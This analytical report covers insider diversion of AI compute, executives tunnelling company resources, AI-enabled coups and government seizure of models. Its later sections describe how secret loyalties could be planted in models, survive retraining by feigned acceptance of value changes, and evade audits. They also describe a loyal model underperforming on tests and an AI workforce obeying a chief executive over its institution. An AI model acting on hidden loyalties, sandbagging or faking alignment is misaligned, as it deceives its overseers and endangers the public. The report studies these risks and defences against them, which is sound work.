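Mining gives little idea of what diverted compute is worth to someone who wants a model. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, one per cent of which, or 1,000 chips, works for a private purpose for a year. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and training keeps it at 40% of that speed on average. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total is

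1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The diverted chips would therefore need about 19 months to match the compute used to train GPT-4, and 40 years to match Grok 4. Developers have found more efficient training methods since GPT-4, so an insider who knew them could probably train a better model than GPT-4 with the same compute, though it would still be far behind the company's own.

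The diverted time comes to 8.76 million chip-hours. Renting it at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $26 million, which is about 175 times the value of the computing that the bitcoin miner misused at the two American universities. Each $1 change in the hourly price changes the total by nearly $9 million.

An ordinary researcher could hardly hold 1,000 chips for a year without someone asking why. The chips also have to run at the same time over fast connections, because they exchange results at every step of training, so the researcher could not piece together the computing power from spare hours around the cluster. Diverting this much would probably take the head of a large project, or a chief executive who openly redirects the chips.

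Altering an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. On the same assumptions, that is about 420 chip-hours, or 100 chips for a little over four hours, at a cost of about $1,250. An employee with permission to fine-tune the company's model could do this without the hours standing out among ordinary experiments. The amount of compute used is a reasonable warning sign that someone is training a private model from scratch, but it is nearly useless for detecting a small, dangerous change to an existing one.

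### Comparing the records

An operator can look for diversion in power records, chip utilisation data, scheduler logs and approved budgets. Each misses a lot on its own, so the most useful evidence is usually a discrepancy between two of them.

Power use is the hardest to hide, since a working chip draws much more power than an idle one. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the whole cluster would draw 140 megawatts and the 1,000 diverted chips 1.4 megawatts. The reading on the site's main meter could easily change by more than that whenever a large job starts or stops. Meters on each rack are more useful. At Sarov, they could have shown supposedly unused computers running hard at night. But power readings help very little if an unauthorized job replaces an approved one, because the chips draw about the same power for both.

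Chip utilisation, the share of a chip's time or capacity in use, can show that a machine is busy when the schedule lists it as free or under repair, or that a team has reserved chips and left them idle. But it can't distinguish a private job from an approved one that keeps the chips equally busy.

Scheduler logs link jobs to an account and a project. A reviewer might notice jobs from someone who is on holiday, or from a study that ended in March. However, an administrator may be able to log in to a machine and start work without the scheduler, and might also be able to edit the log. The operator therefore needs a log that no one can edit, like the one RAND proposes for access to weights, and needs to compare it with the readings from the chips.

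Comparing the hours charged with the approved budget shows when a project has used more than its share. It does not reveal diversion that stays within the budget, and research budgets have to be loose because nobody knows beforehand which experiments will fail. In the earlier example, the 3% allowance for failed jobs would be more than enough to cover a 1% diversion.

A more demanding check compares the hours charged with the work produced. Suppose a team reports training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10²² operations, or about 42,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the project was charged for 60,000, about 18,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, worth some $55,000. The team may have diverted them, or its code may have been inefficient and run at 28% utilisation, which would account for the entire gap. A reviewer would need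 to check the utilisation readings and the records of failed runs before accusing anyone.

The operator can also repeat some of the training. If the team keeps its checkpoints and a record of which data it used in which order, an auditor can start from one checkpoint, rerun a short stretch and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The auditor can do this for a random sample of stretches. If 5% of the recorded stretches were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. A match shows that the reported training took place, but not that the project needed it.

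Diverted computing work is hardest to find when someone has labelled it as legitimate research. For example, the head of a team might register a project on forecasting, train a model on market prices and privately give it to a friend's fund. The power readings, utilisation, logs and budget would all agree, and rerunning the training would confirm that he had trained the model he described. To discover the project's real purpose, a reviewer would have to ask why the study needed market prices and where the finished model went. The reviewer must understand the research well enough to doubt the answers, and should not report to the person giving them.

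### Recognising the kind of work

Software can do part of this review by classifying jobs by their pattern of activity. Training a large model typically keeps many chips busy together, with heavy traffic between them and regular pauses to save checkpoints. When a model is serving customers, activity rises and falls with their requests. Cryptocurrency mining keeps processors busy for long periods but needs little communication between them. Software trained on these patterns can flag a likely mining job without anyone reading the user's code or data, which is useful to a cloud company that has promised its customers privacy.

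A classifier's accuracy on jobs from users with nothing to hide is weak evidence that it would correctly label a job someone had deliberately disguised, for instance by adding pointless traffic between chips. It also identifies the type of computation, not its purpose. A model that picks shares for a private fund can train in the same way as one that predicts electricity demand, so even a perfect classifier would label both jobs as training.

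False alarms are also a problem, as they are when employers screen people. Suppose staff submit 20,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are improper, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 19 improper jobs and about 400 legitimate ones. But jobs are easier to review than people because reviewers can start with the largest. If 200 jobs account for most of the chip-hours, a small team could review them all in a month. The team would probably find a private training run on 1,000 chips but miss an afternoon of fine-tuning.

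Reviewers should keep their thresholds secret. An employee who knew that they read every job above 10,000 chip-hours could avoid review by submitting two jobs of 9,000. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their insider monitoring to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing the details could show malicious insiders how to evade it.

### Diverting compute to run agents

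Until recently, someone who diverted compute got cryptocurrency or the results of a calculation. Diverted chips can now also supply labour, because models can work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Generating text is less efficient than training, so this estimate assumes the chips run at only 10% of their top speed. If each agent uses a model with 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second, the 1,000 diverted chips could produce 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 10,000 agents at once. Agents also have to read long files and wait for other programs, but even a tenth of that number would be 1,000 agents working day and night.

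Much smaller diversions become worthwhile too. On the same assumptions, a single server with eight chips could run about 80 agents, or eight on the more cautious estimate. Eight chips are less than 0.01% of the cluster, far too few to show up in a budget review. Each copy of the model can run on one server or a small group, so the agents don't need 1,000 chips with fast connections between them. An insider could use scattered spare machines that would be nearly useless for training a large model, and the agents could produce something useful in their first hour.

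Delaney and colleagues warn that internal models increase the damage a malicious insider can do. An engineer with a few unnoticed servers would need fewer accomplices, as would the coup plotters described earlier.

Agents may be easier to monitor than training runs in one respect. Staff normally reach them through the company's internal service, which can log instructions and answers, and a reviewer can judge a written request to break into a network much more easily than the readings from a training job. Someone who wanted to avoid those logs would need the weights to run a private copy of the model. Restricting access to the weights therefore also limits what an insider can do with diverted chips.

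Agents also make the cluster's own records harder to interpret. According to Delaney and colleagues, models that automate AI research will need compute to run experiments. If an agent submits the jobs, the account in the log may belong to an employee who gave it a broad instruction three days earlier, and the agent may have written the job descriptions. An employee accused of diverting compute could say, perhaps correctly, that the agent misunderstood her. The developer could check this only if it had kept her original instruction with the record of each job.

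## How a developer's leaders could turn its resources to their own ends

An engineer who diverts a thousand chips has to hide it from the people who check the records, but those people work for the chief executive, who can order the chips moved. Courts and economists have long studied such conflicts of interest, mostly over money or property, and their work covers most of what an AI developer's leaders could do with its resources today. A more recent argument concerns what leaders could do once AI can replace the staff whose cooperation they now need.

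### Tunnelling

Tunnelling is the transfer of a company's assets or profits to those who control it, at the expense of its other owners. The word became common in the Czech Republic in the 1990s, when insiders emptied newly privatised companies as if through a tunnel. *Tunneling* (2000), by the economists Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, argued that much of the practice was legal, even in rich countries.

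People who control a company can move assets out of it by selling them cheaply to another firm they own, overpaying themselves, or taking a business opportunity the company could have used. They can also leave the assets in the company and increase their own stake in it, for instance by having it issue them new shares below the market price.

In one French case from the paper, the Peronnet family controlled a company and set up a second one that it alone owned. The second company bought land, built a warehouse and leased it to the first. A minority shareholder complained that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to the first company. The court sided with the family, partly because the first company had benefited from the warehouse.

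An AI developer's leaders could enrich themselves by having it rent chips at an inflated price from a firm they own. For example, a chief executive's firm might charge the developer 10% above the market rate. If the chips would cost $1 billion a year at the market rate, his firm would collect an extra $100 million a year. The developer would still get all the chips it paid to rent, and its board may have approved the contract like any other.

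### How much a manager would take

*Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis* (Johnson, Boone and colleagues, 1999) found that measures of corporate governance, especially the protection of minority shareholders, explained the falls in emerging markets' currencies and share prices in 1997–98 better than standard macroeconomic measures did. The paper suggests this may be because managers in weakly governed countries take more from their companies when business prospects get worse.

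A short piece of algebra shows why that might happen. A manager owns a share *a* of a company that has an amount *I* to invest. Each dollar the company invests honestly returns *R* dollars, so *R* = 1.5 means a profit of 50%. The manager can take an amount *S* for himself, but taking it costs him S²/2k in legal risk and the trouble of concealment. This cost rises faster than the amount, because large thefts are harder to hide. The number *k* stands for the quality of governance, and it runs backwards: a large *k* means that stealing is cheap and governance is weak. The manager's total gain is

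S − S²/2k + aR(I − S).

He keeps taking until one more dollar would gain him no more than his share of what that dollar would have earned in the business. At that point 1 − S/k = aR, so the amount he takes is

S* = k(1 − aR).

If *aR* is 1 or more, the manager takes nothing. Suppose instead that he owns 20% of the company, *R* is 1.5 and *k* is $50 million. He then takes $35 million, or $39 million if prospects worsen and *R* falls to 1.1. With a 60% stake, he would take only $5 million when *R* is 1.5, but $17 million when it is 1.1. A large shareholding therefore restrains a manager much less once the business's prospects worsen.

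Some evidence is consistent with this account. In *Investor protection and corporate valuation* (2001), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues built a related model and tested it on 539 large firms in 27 wealthy countries. Investors valued firms more highly where the law protected small shareholders better and where the controlling shareholder had a larger claim on the profits. Both studies compare whole countries or firms, though, and neither includes direct observations of managers deciding what to steal.

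Governance can change *k* even if no one is caught stealing. NBER's *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* summarises research suggesting that the best approach to large self-dealing transactions combines full disclosure with approval by shareholders who have no interest in the deal. A contract is harder to arrange when a manager must explain it to people who would lose from it.

The same calculation works for compute, except that a dollar's worth of chip time, unlike a stolen dollar, may be worth more or less than a dollar to the person who diverts it. If *v* is its private value to him, he takes k(v − aR). Suppose a chief executive owns 13% of one company and half of another, and both would earn $1.50 from each dollar of compute. He personally gains 75 cents (*v*) when the second company uses it and 19.5 cents (*aR*) when the first does. With *k* still at $50 million, he would move about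 $28 million of compute from the first company to the second. At $3 per chip-hour, that is a little over 1,000 chips for a year. He may honestly believe that the second company will use the chips well, so he need not be a thief in the ordinary sense.

Better AI makes the problem worse in this version. If the returns from compute double in both companies, *v* and *R* both double, and so does the diversion, unless governance improves. But there is no good way to put a value on political power in this formula. A leader who wanted control of a state would have a very large *v*, and giving him a few per cent more of the company's shares would do little to dissuade him.

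### The chips Tesla had ordered

In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails about chips for Elon Musk's companies. According to a December 2023 memo, Musk was redirecting 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips meant for Tesla to his social network X, and Tesla would get chips from X's later orders in exchange. Musk ran Tesla and owned about 13% of it. He also controlled X and xAI.

Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He added that an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would house 50,000 H100s.

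Later that month a pension fund and two other shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors. National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion* quotes their claim of "brazen disloyalty" and reports their allegation that at least 11 employees had left Tesla for xAI. According to that article, the chips went to X, while Quartz describes a complaint that they went to xAI. The difference hardly matters for Tesla, because Musk controlled both. The shareholders also cited Musk's January 2024 post that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI without about 25% of the votes and would otherwise "prefer to build products outside of Tesla".

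This post suggests a motive that the share of profits in the formula doesn't cover. More votes would have given Musk control over what Tesla built, regardless of dividends. The shareholders could treat his post as a threat to withhold AI work from the company, but he could say he had told them openly where he would work and on what terms.

The suit was derivative, so shareholders brought it on Tesla's behalf and any damages would go to the company. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025) reported that the defendants called the claims "a laundry list of disagreements" in a motion to dismiss. No court has yet decided whether they were right, because the case became a dispute over where it should be heard.

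Tesla was moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas at the time, and its proposed new by-laws would require derivative suits to go to Texas courts. Shareholders filed three suits in Delaware on 24 May, 10 June and 13 June 2024, and Tesla's shareholders approved the move a few hours after the last one was filed (Mondaq, *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse*). On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three, holding that the new by-law covered them. The investors appealed, and in September they were still asking the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*).

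The place matters because Texas lets companies restrict these suits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains. Under a 2025 law, a company can set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for anyone who sues on its behalf, and Tesla chose 3%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion in shares. The restriction might also apply to earlier events. *Coinbase Ruling Showcases A Texas Reincorporation Benefit* (Cooper, Hanft and Talarides, 2026) describes an October decision in which a Texas judge applied Texas law on who may sue, although the alleged misconduct dated from when the company was incorporated in Delaware. In the formula, rules like these raise *k* because they make a leader less likely to face a trial.

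If Tesla did lose the use of 12,000 chips, each month of delay would have cost it about $26 million at $3 per chip-hour. If Musk was right about the unfinished building, the lost chip time was worth nothing. But Nvidia's chips were scarce in 2023, so an early place in the queue was valuable even to a buyer who wasn't ready for them. An independent director would have asked what X was prepared to pay for Tesla's place. A trial might establish whether anyone did.

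The public evidence shows that Musk moved an asset from one company he ran to another, with an obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't show misappropriation. His explanation describes a reasonable business judgement, and records of the building's power supply could confirm or refute it. American courts usually defer to directors' business judgements, but they scrutinise a deal much more closely when the person who decides it is on both sides of it.

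### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the board crisis in which Sutskever had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that products had taken priority over safety. OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% of compute. They said that leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although its total use never came close to the promised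 amount.

Altman publicly replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was integrating the team into its wider research. Neither statement included a figure for the compute the team had received.

The promise could have meant a fifth of OpenAI's chips at all times, or a fixed total that the team would use up over four years. If that total were spread evenly, the team would have been entitled to only about 4% by the time OpenAI broke it up. The promise also covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If the company's supply later grew fivefold, the team's fifth would shrink to 4% of the new total. OpenAI could have made the promise easier for outsiders to check by publishing the number of chip-hours.

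If Fortune's sources were right about the refusals, the company broke its promise on almost any reading, though on the evidence so far this was not misappropriation. Executives had the authority to allocate compute, and nobody has shown that the team's share was used for anyone's private benefit. It could have gone to products or other research, which are normal uses. Wanting more chips for a product is a business judgement, but it doesn't explain why the company made the promise or why it didn't announce that it had changed its mind.

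The episode shows that a research team can do little when leaders decide who gets the chips. Its members could complain, resign and talk to reporters, and some did. That matters for the more ambitious argument about AI and power, which depends on leaders no longer needing such people.

### Accomplices and AI workers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make that argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, their April 2025 report for Forethought. The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts. They estimate that if such AI were as efficient as the human brain, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of it by 2030. The copies would work about five times as many hours as people do, making them equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers.

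Those figures are far above anything that exists. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. But the argument doesn't depend on having billions of workers, since even a thousandth of the lower estimate would be five million.

An AI-enabled coup needs AI workers to replace people whose consent a leader would otherwise have to win. Without them, a coup requires soldiers who will obey, officers who will stand aside, and civil servants and workers who will keep the country running afterwards. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that for Ghana to function well, other parts of society had to go along with whoever held power, but that sufficiently powerful AI might replace those groups.

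Replacing accomplices with obedient software also makes a plot easier to keep secret. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plan, a plot that needs 50 people stays secret about 8% of the time, while one that needs five stays secret 77% of the time. Real plotters choose people they trust, so the 8% figure is too low, but needing 45 fewer people would still reduce the risk of exposure.

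Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A soldier ordered to arrest the legislature therefore has good reason to think that another unit will come to stop him. A robot trained to obey the head of state would follow the order regardless of what other units were likely to do.

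Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for an AI workforce that openly follows one leader, or a few, instead of the institution. Leaders could bring this about through small steps that sound reasonable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers argue that this would harm productivity. Later, the chief executive tells the system to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him, and it complies because the law may not clearly forbid this.

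A head of state could make a similar case for military robots, since he is often the formal commander of the armed forces. An AI that follows both the law and its commander must choose when the two conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is. Engineers can't avoid this problem by telling the system to be loyal to "the institution", because someone has to speak on the institution's behalf.

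### Secret loyalties

If an AI model is openly loyal to a leader, other people can object, but they can't object to a loyalty they don't know about. Forethought thinks the person a secret loyalty serves, whom researchers call the principal, is most likely to be a company executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how such a loyalty could spread. The chief executive has the company's obedient AI researchers put it into the next model. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. Eventually an army buys weapons that one of these models designed or controls.

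Each link in the chain needs something that doesn't yet exist or exists only in simple form. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have already trained the basic ingredient, secret loyalties, into open-weight models, and that these loyalties escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only questions and answers. No public evidence shows that a developer's leader has planted one.

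The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users noticed in July 2025 searching for Musk's opinions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI changed the model's instructions and said that the model, having no opinion of its own, had looked for what the company or Musk might have said. If that is right, nobody deliberately made the model loyal to Musk. The searches were also easy to find because they appeared in the model's displayed reasoning. The case shows that a model can come to favour its developer's owner, but someone plotting to misuse a model would need to hide its loyalty much better.

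Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026) describes what would make a secretly loyal model dangerous. The model must learn the loyalty its principal intended, hide it from the developer, and be capable enough and widely enough used to do serious harm. The first condition seems hard to meet because training often has side effects. For example, models that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to praise violence and say that AI should enslave people. Similarly, someone who trained a model to subtly favor one government might get one that supports dictators everywhere, which testers would notice. Banerjee doesn't expect this problem to last, because in two recent papers planted loyalties did not spread this way.

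A loyalty planted in a model during training also has to survive the training that follows. If an AI researcher working for an executive inserts it in the ninth month of a year-long run, the remaining three months of legitimate training might remove it. To prevent this, the attacker would have to make the model resist changes to its values, perhaps by having it pretend to accept them. Inserting the loyalty at the very end of the run would avoid those three months, but developers keep updating their models after release, and those updates might remove it too.

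### Exclusive access

A leader might not need loyal robots or hidden loyalties if he alone could use AI that is far better than everyone else's. Forethought expects access to such AI to narrow in two ways. Fewer companies may be able to compete as costs rise, AI speeds up its own development, or a government merges the leading projects. Within a company, staff may lose access to the most dangerous abilities while the chief executive keeps it on the grounds that he needs it for his work. Leaders can also give their own projects more compute. The superalignment dispute is a mild example of leaders using the same power to refuse compute.

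Automating AI research would further narrow access to the newest models. Researchers now have access because they need these models to build the next ones. If AI did that work, a company could withdraw the researchers' access without slowing development, and they would no longer know what its best model could do. A secretly loyal model could also do badly on tests at its principal's request, so that outsiders underestimated it.

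The three dangers also reinforce one another. A workforce that obeys the chief executive can plant secret loyalties in AI models, and a secretly loyal model can do its best work only for him. He can then ask it how to persuade the army to buy robots that obey only one person.

### Rival developers

Several companies make AI of similar quality, and each has an interest in exposing a competitor preparing a coup. Forethought accepts that the danger is considerably greater with one leading project, but still considers it serious with several.

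The advantage a lead gives a developer depends on how long it lasts and how fast AI is progressing. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old rate. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal six months of earlier progress, which would hardly let a company overpower a state. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on a much larger acceleration than anyone has measured.

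Competitors also have to be able to use their capabilities. A rival model of equal quality does nothing to stop a coup if the army uses only one supplier. Forethought therefore wants armies to buy from several developers.

### Staff who would notice

In 2026, a chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in the company's AI would still need help from technical staff, any of whom could refuse or tell a regulator. But the company's AI now does much of the work that those staff would otherwise have seen. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

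People check only a tiny fraction of this activity. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 of the 50 to 100 million records of AI activity each week. Staff read about 50 of the flagged records, or one in every one to two million of the total.

These figures only partly support Forethought's case. The companies chose what to disclose and how to count it. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that pursues its own aims, and they found that people still set the direction of research and make the major decisions about training and release. An executive with a secret project would have to be one of those people or get the project past them. Automated monitors could also detect the project, unless the executive could switch them off.

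Staff also have power over leaders because the company can't operate without them. OpenAI's employees used this power in the 2023 board crisis, when nearly all of them threatened to leave. Such a threat would have no force at a company where AI could immediately take over their jobs, so it is more useful to ask how many staff the company still needs than how many might notice misuse.

### From research to physical power

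Software, however capable, cannot physically hold a parliament building. A company that designed a new drone would still need factories, materials, test flights and people who would keep quiet about the work. These physical requirements are a strong objection to any takeover scenario set in the next year or two.

Forethought argues that a plotter could use weapons that somebody else built. If an army relied heavily on autonomous systems, he could hack them or activate a loyalty already in them. Disabling some and seizing others might be enough, since coups have succeeded with small forces. Forethought also describes a company that builds enough factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business to quickly turn them into an army. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though such robots would first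 have to become far more capable.

Both routes assume that machines have replaced soldiers on a large scale. Without that, a leader could still use AI for election strategy, propaganda or false messages telling officers that a coup had already succeeded. These might make a traditional coup easier, but people would still have to carry it out, and could refuse. One person would therefore need autonomous armies or very capable robots to seize a country with no human help, though AI might reduce the number of accomplices needed even without them.

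### The defenders' advantages

Banerjee worries about company leaders as much as Forethought does, but he argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AI (AI that acquired bad aims by accident). Someone has to create a secret loyalty deliberately, which gives investigators several things to look for.

The attacker must tell a model doing AI research what to do, probably in plain language, so defenders can concentrate on what people write to the models, which is much less work than monitoring everything the models do. Defenders can also practise the attack on a copy and study the traces it leaves. If they catch the person responsible, they can dismiss or prosecute him, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run.

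Different companies' models are also unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so a government could have models from three companies check one another's work and investigate when they disagree. Auditors could also test a model for loyalty to each likely principal, because the list is short. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority people, such as heads of state and chief executives, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes technical insiders. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, testing 25 names would usually produce no false alarms, and testing 2,000 would produce about 20, which is still few enough to investigate.

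Most of these advantages are weaker against a chief executive than against an engineer. A chief executive may be able to exempt his own messages from the logs or choose who reads them. The company can't easily dismiss him, and the investigators may report to him. *AI Integrity* describes insiders as limited to their own access and expertise, which poorly describes someone who can order others to grant him access. A test that checks a model for loyalty to named people would also miss a loyalty to whoever types a particular password.

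Cross-checking requires comparable models, but Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others. He gives no detailed case for this. His argument is persuasive for a world with several strong developers and logs that executives can't tamper with. Without those, a secret loyalty may in principle be easier to detect than misalignment, but nobody outside the leader's circle will have the means to look for one.

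### What Claude Mythos changed

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous for general release, mainly because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company limited access to its staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, who included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to use the model to find and repair flaws before others had comparable tools.

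According to commentary on coup risk, the model made some plots more plausible because a small group could use it to disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment without recruiting many skilled hackers. Glasswing reduced that danger by giving defenders a head start, but it also left one private company to decide which systems deserved protection and whom to trust, with no public rules for the choice. On this view, who controls access to such models is a more immediate problem than an AI that could carry out a coup by itself. Governments that can't secure their own networks without an American company's permission may come to see that as a loss of sovereignty, and plotters may see the company as a target to infiltrate or pressure.

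In a report a year earlier, Forethought had recommended giving powerful hacking abilities first to those who protect critical systems, and the release followed that part of its advice. Forethought had also recommended that several independent parties monitor how people used those abilities.

Mythos is weaker evidence that one leader will have a model to himself. Many employees could use it before the announcement, and several large companies could use it afterwards, including Google, a direct competitor. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's executives used it for private ends. The case does show that a developer can withhold a model with serious offensive abilities from the public for good safety reasons. An executive who wanted such a model for his own purposes could give the same reasons, and outsiders would at first find it hard to tell the difference.

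## Seizure and direction by governments and officials

Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos. Governments can take such decisions away from a developer, and the American government has begun to do so. By July 2026 it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government may have good reasons for such an order, but an official who wanted a model or a computing cluster for himself or his party could issue one that looked much the same.

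### Requisition, pressure and capture

In a requisition, a government takes or uses private property by legal compulsion. Governments can also pressure owners without taking their property, for instance by cancelling contracts or withholding a licence if they refuse a demand. Either power becomes capture when officials use it for private or factional ends.

| Question | Requisition | Pressure | Capture |
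|---|---|---|---|
| What is the legal authority? | A law that allows compulsory use or taking | The power to choose suppliers, license or investigate | Often a valid power, used for something else |
| What is the stated purpose? | A specific public need | Better terms, or compliance with a rule | A public need that the actual use doesn't match |
| Does the owner get compensation? | Yes | Usually not, since the owner keeps the property | Perhaps, if officials are keeping up appearances |
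| Who can review it? | Courts and the legislature | Courts, often after the damage | Nobody, if officials can hide the use |
| Who benefits? | The public | The public, if the demand is reasonable | An official, a party or a friendly company |

Suppose a health ministry requisitions 5,000 chips for 60 days to design vaccines in an epidemic. At $3 per chip-hour, it owes the owner about $21.6 million. If the minister's staff use the chips at night to work out which opposition candidates are short of money, the order and the invoice stay the same. Someone would have to inspect the computing jobs to discover the misuse, and the ministry might have classified them.

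Pressure is harder to judge. A government, like any customer, may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But it is also a regulator and a prosecutor, and it can tell its other suppliers to avoid the seller, so its refusal can work as a punishment.

### American powers over compute and weights

The American law most likely to be applied to an AI developer is the Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government pays for what it orders, and wilful refusal is a crime. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in the 1950s.

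Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. According to the legal site Lawfare, the extension in force in early 2026 ran through September, so any later order would depend on a renewal. President Biden had already applied the Act to AI in an order, since rescinded, that required developers to report on training, safety tests and model weights.

The Defense Production Act fits compute best. An order requiring a cloud company to run a defence job on 10,000 chips ahead of its other work would be much like a wartime order for steel. Model weights are a harder case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways".

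Federal rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that its usage limits are regular terms and that it has never sold its weights. The government could reply that removing two contract clauses from a model's terms does not make it a different product, that the Commerce Department can override these exceptions, and that Congress wrote the allocation power broadly. No court has settled the matter.

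An order to retrain a model would be even more doubtful, because the company's engineers would have to make something new. The developer could also argue that choosing how its model answers is expression protected by the First Amendment. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers writing about the Anthropic dispute, consider the threat to make a company redesign its safeguards probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

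A government that had the weights might be able to alter the model without the company's engineers, since fine-tuning takes little compute, though it would still need people who knew how to do it. The legal question of handing over weights therefore matters more in practice than the question of altering them.

Other powers depend on war or emergency. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities, with compensation, after he proclaims a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether an AI data centre is such a facility. The Military Selective Service Act lets him take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so it is less useful against an American developer's own chips.

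A US president has a weak legal basis for seizing private property without a statute that authorizes it. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

If the government lawfully took a developer's weights, the Fifth Amendment would probably require it to compensate the developer. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. But the amount of compensation would be hard to set, because the developer would still have its model. Its loss might be small if the government's copy stayed on a military network, but large if that copy leaked.

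### China's powers over companies

China's government has broader powers on paper. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police and security agencies need data. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation. The state also holds small stakes with special rights in some technology companies, including 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary.

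These laws include procedural limits, and little public evidence shows how officials have used the laws on AI developers. Chinese developers have much less access to independent review. China's administrative courts cannot hear cases about acts of state in national defence, so a developer there could hardly have brought the lawsuits that Anthropic filed in 2026.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic and the Pentagon mostly agree on the early facts of their dispute, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

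The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, under a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

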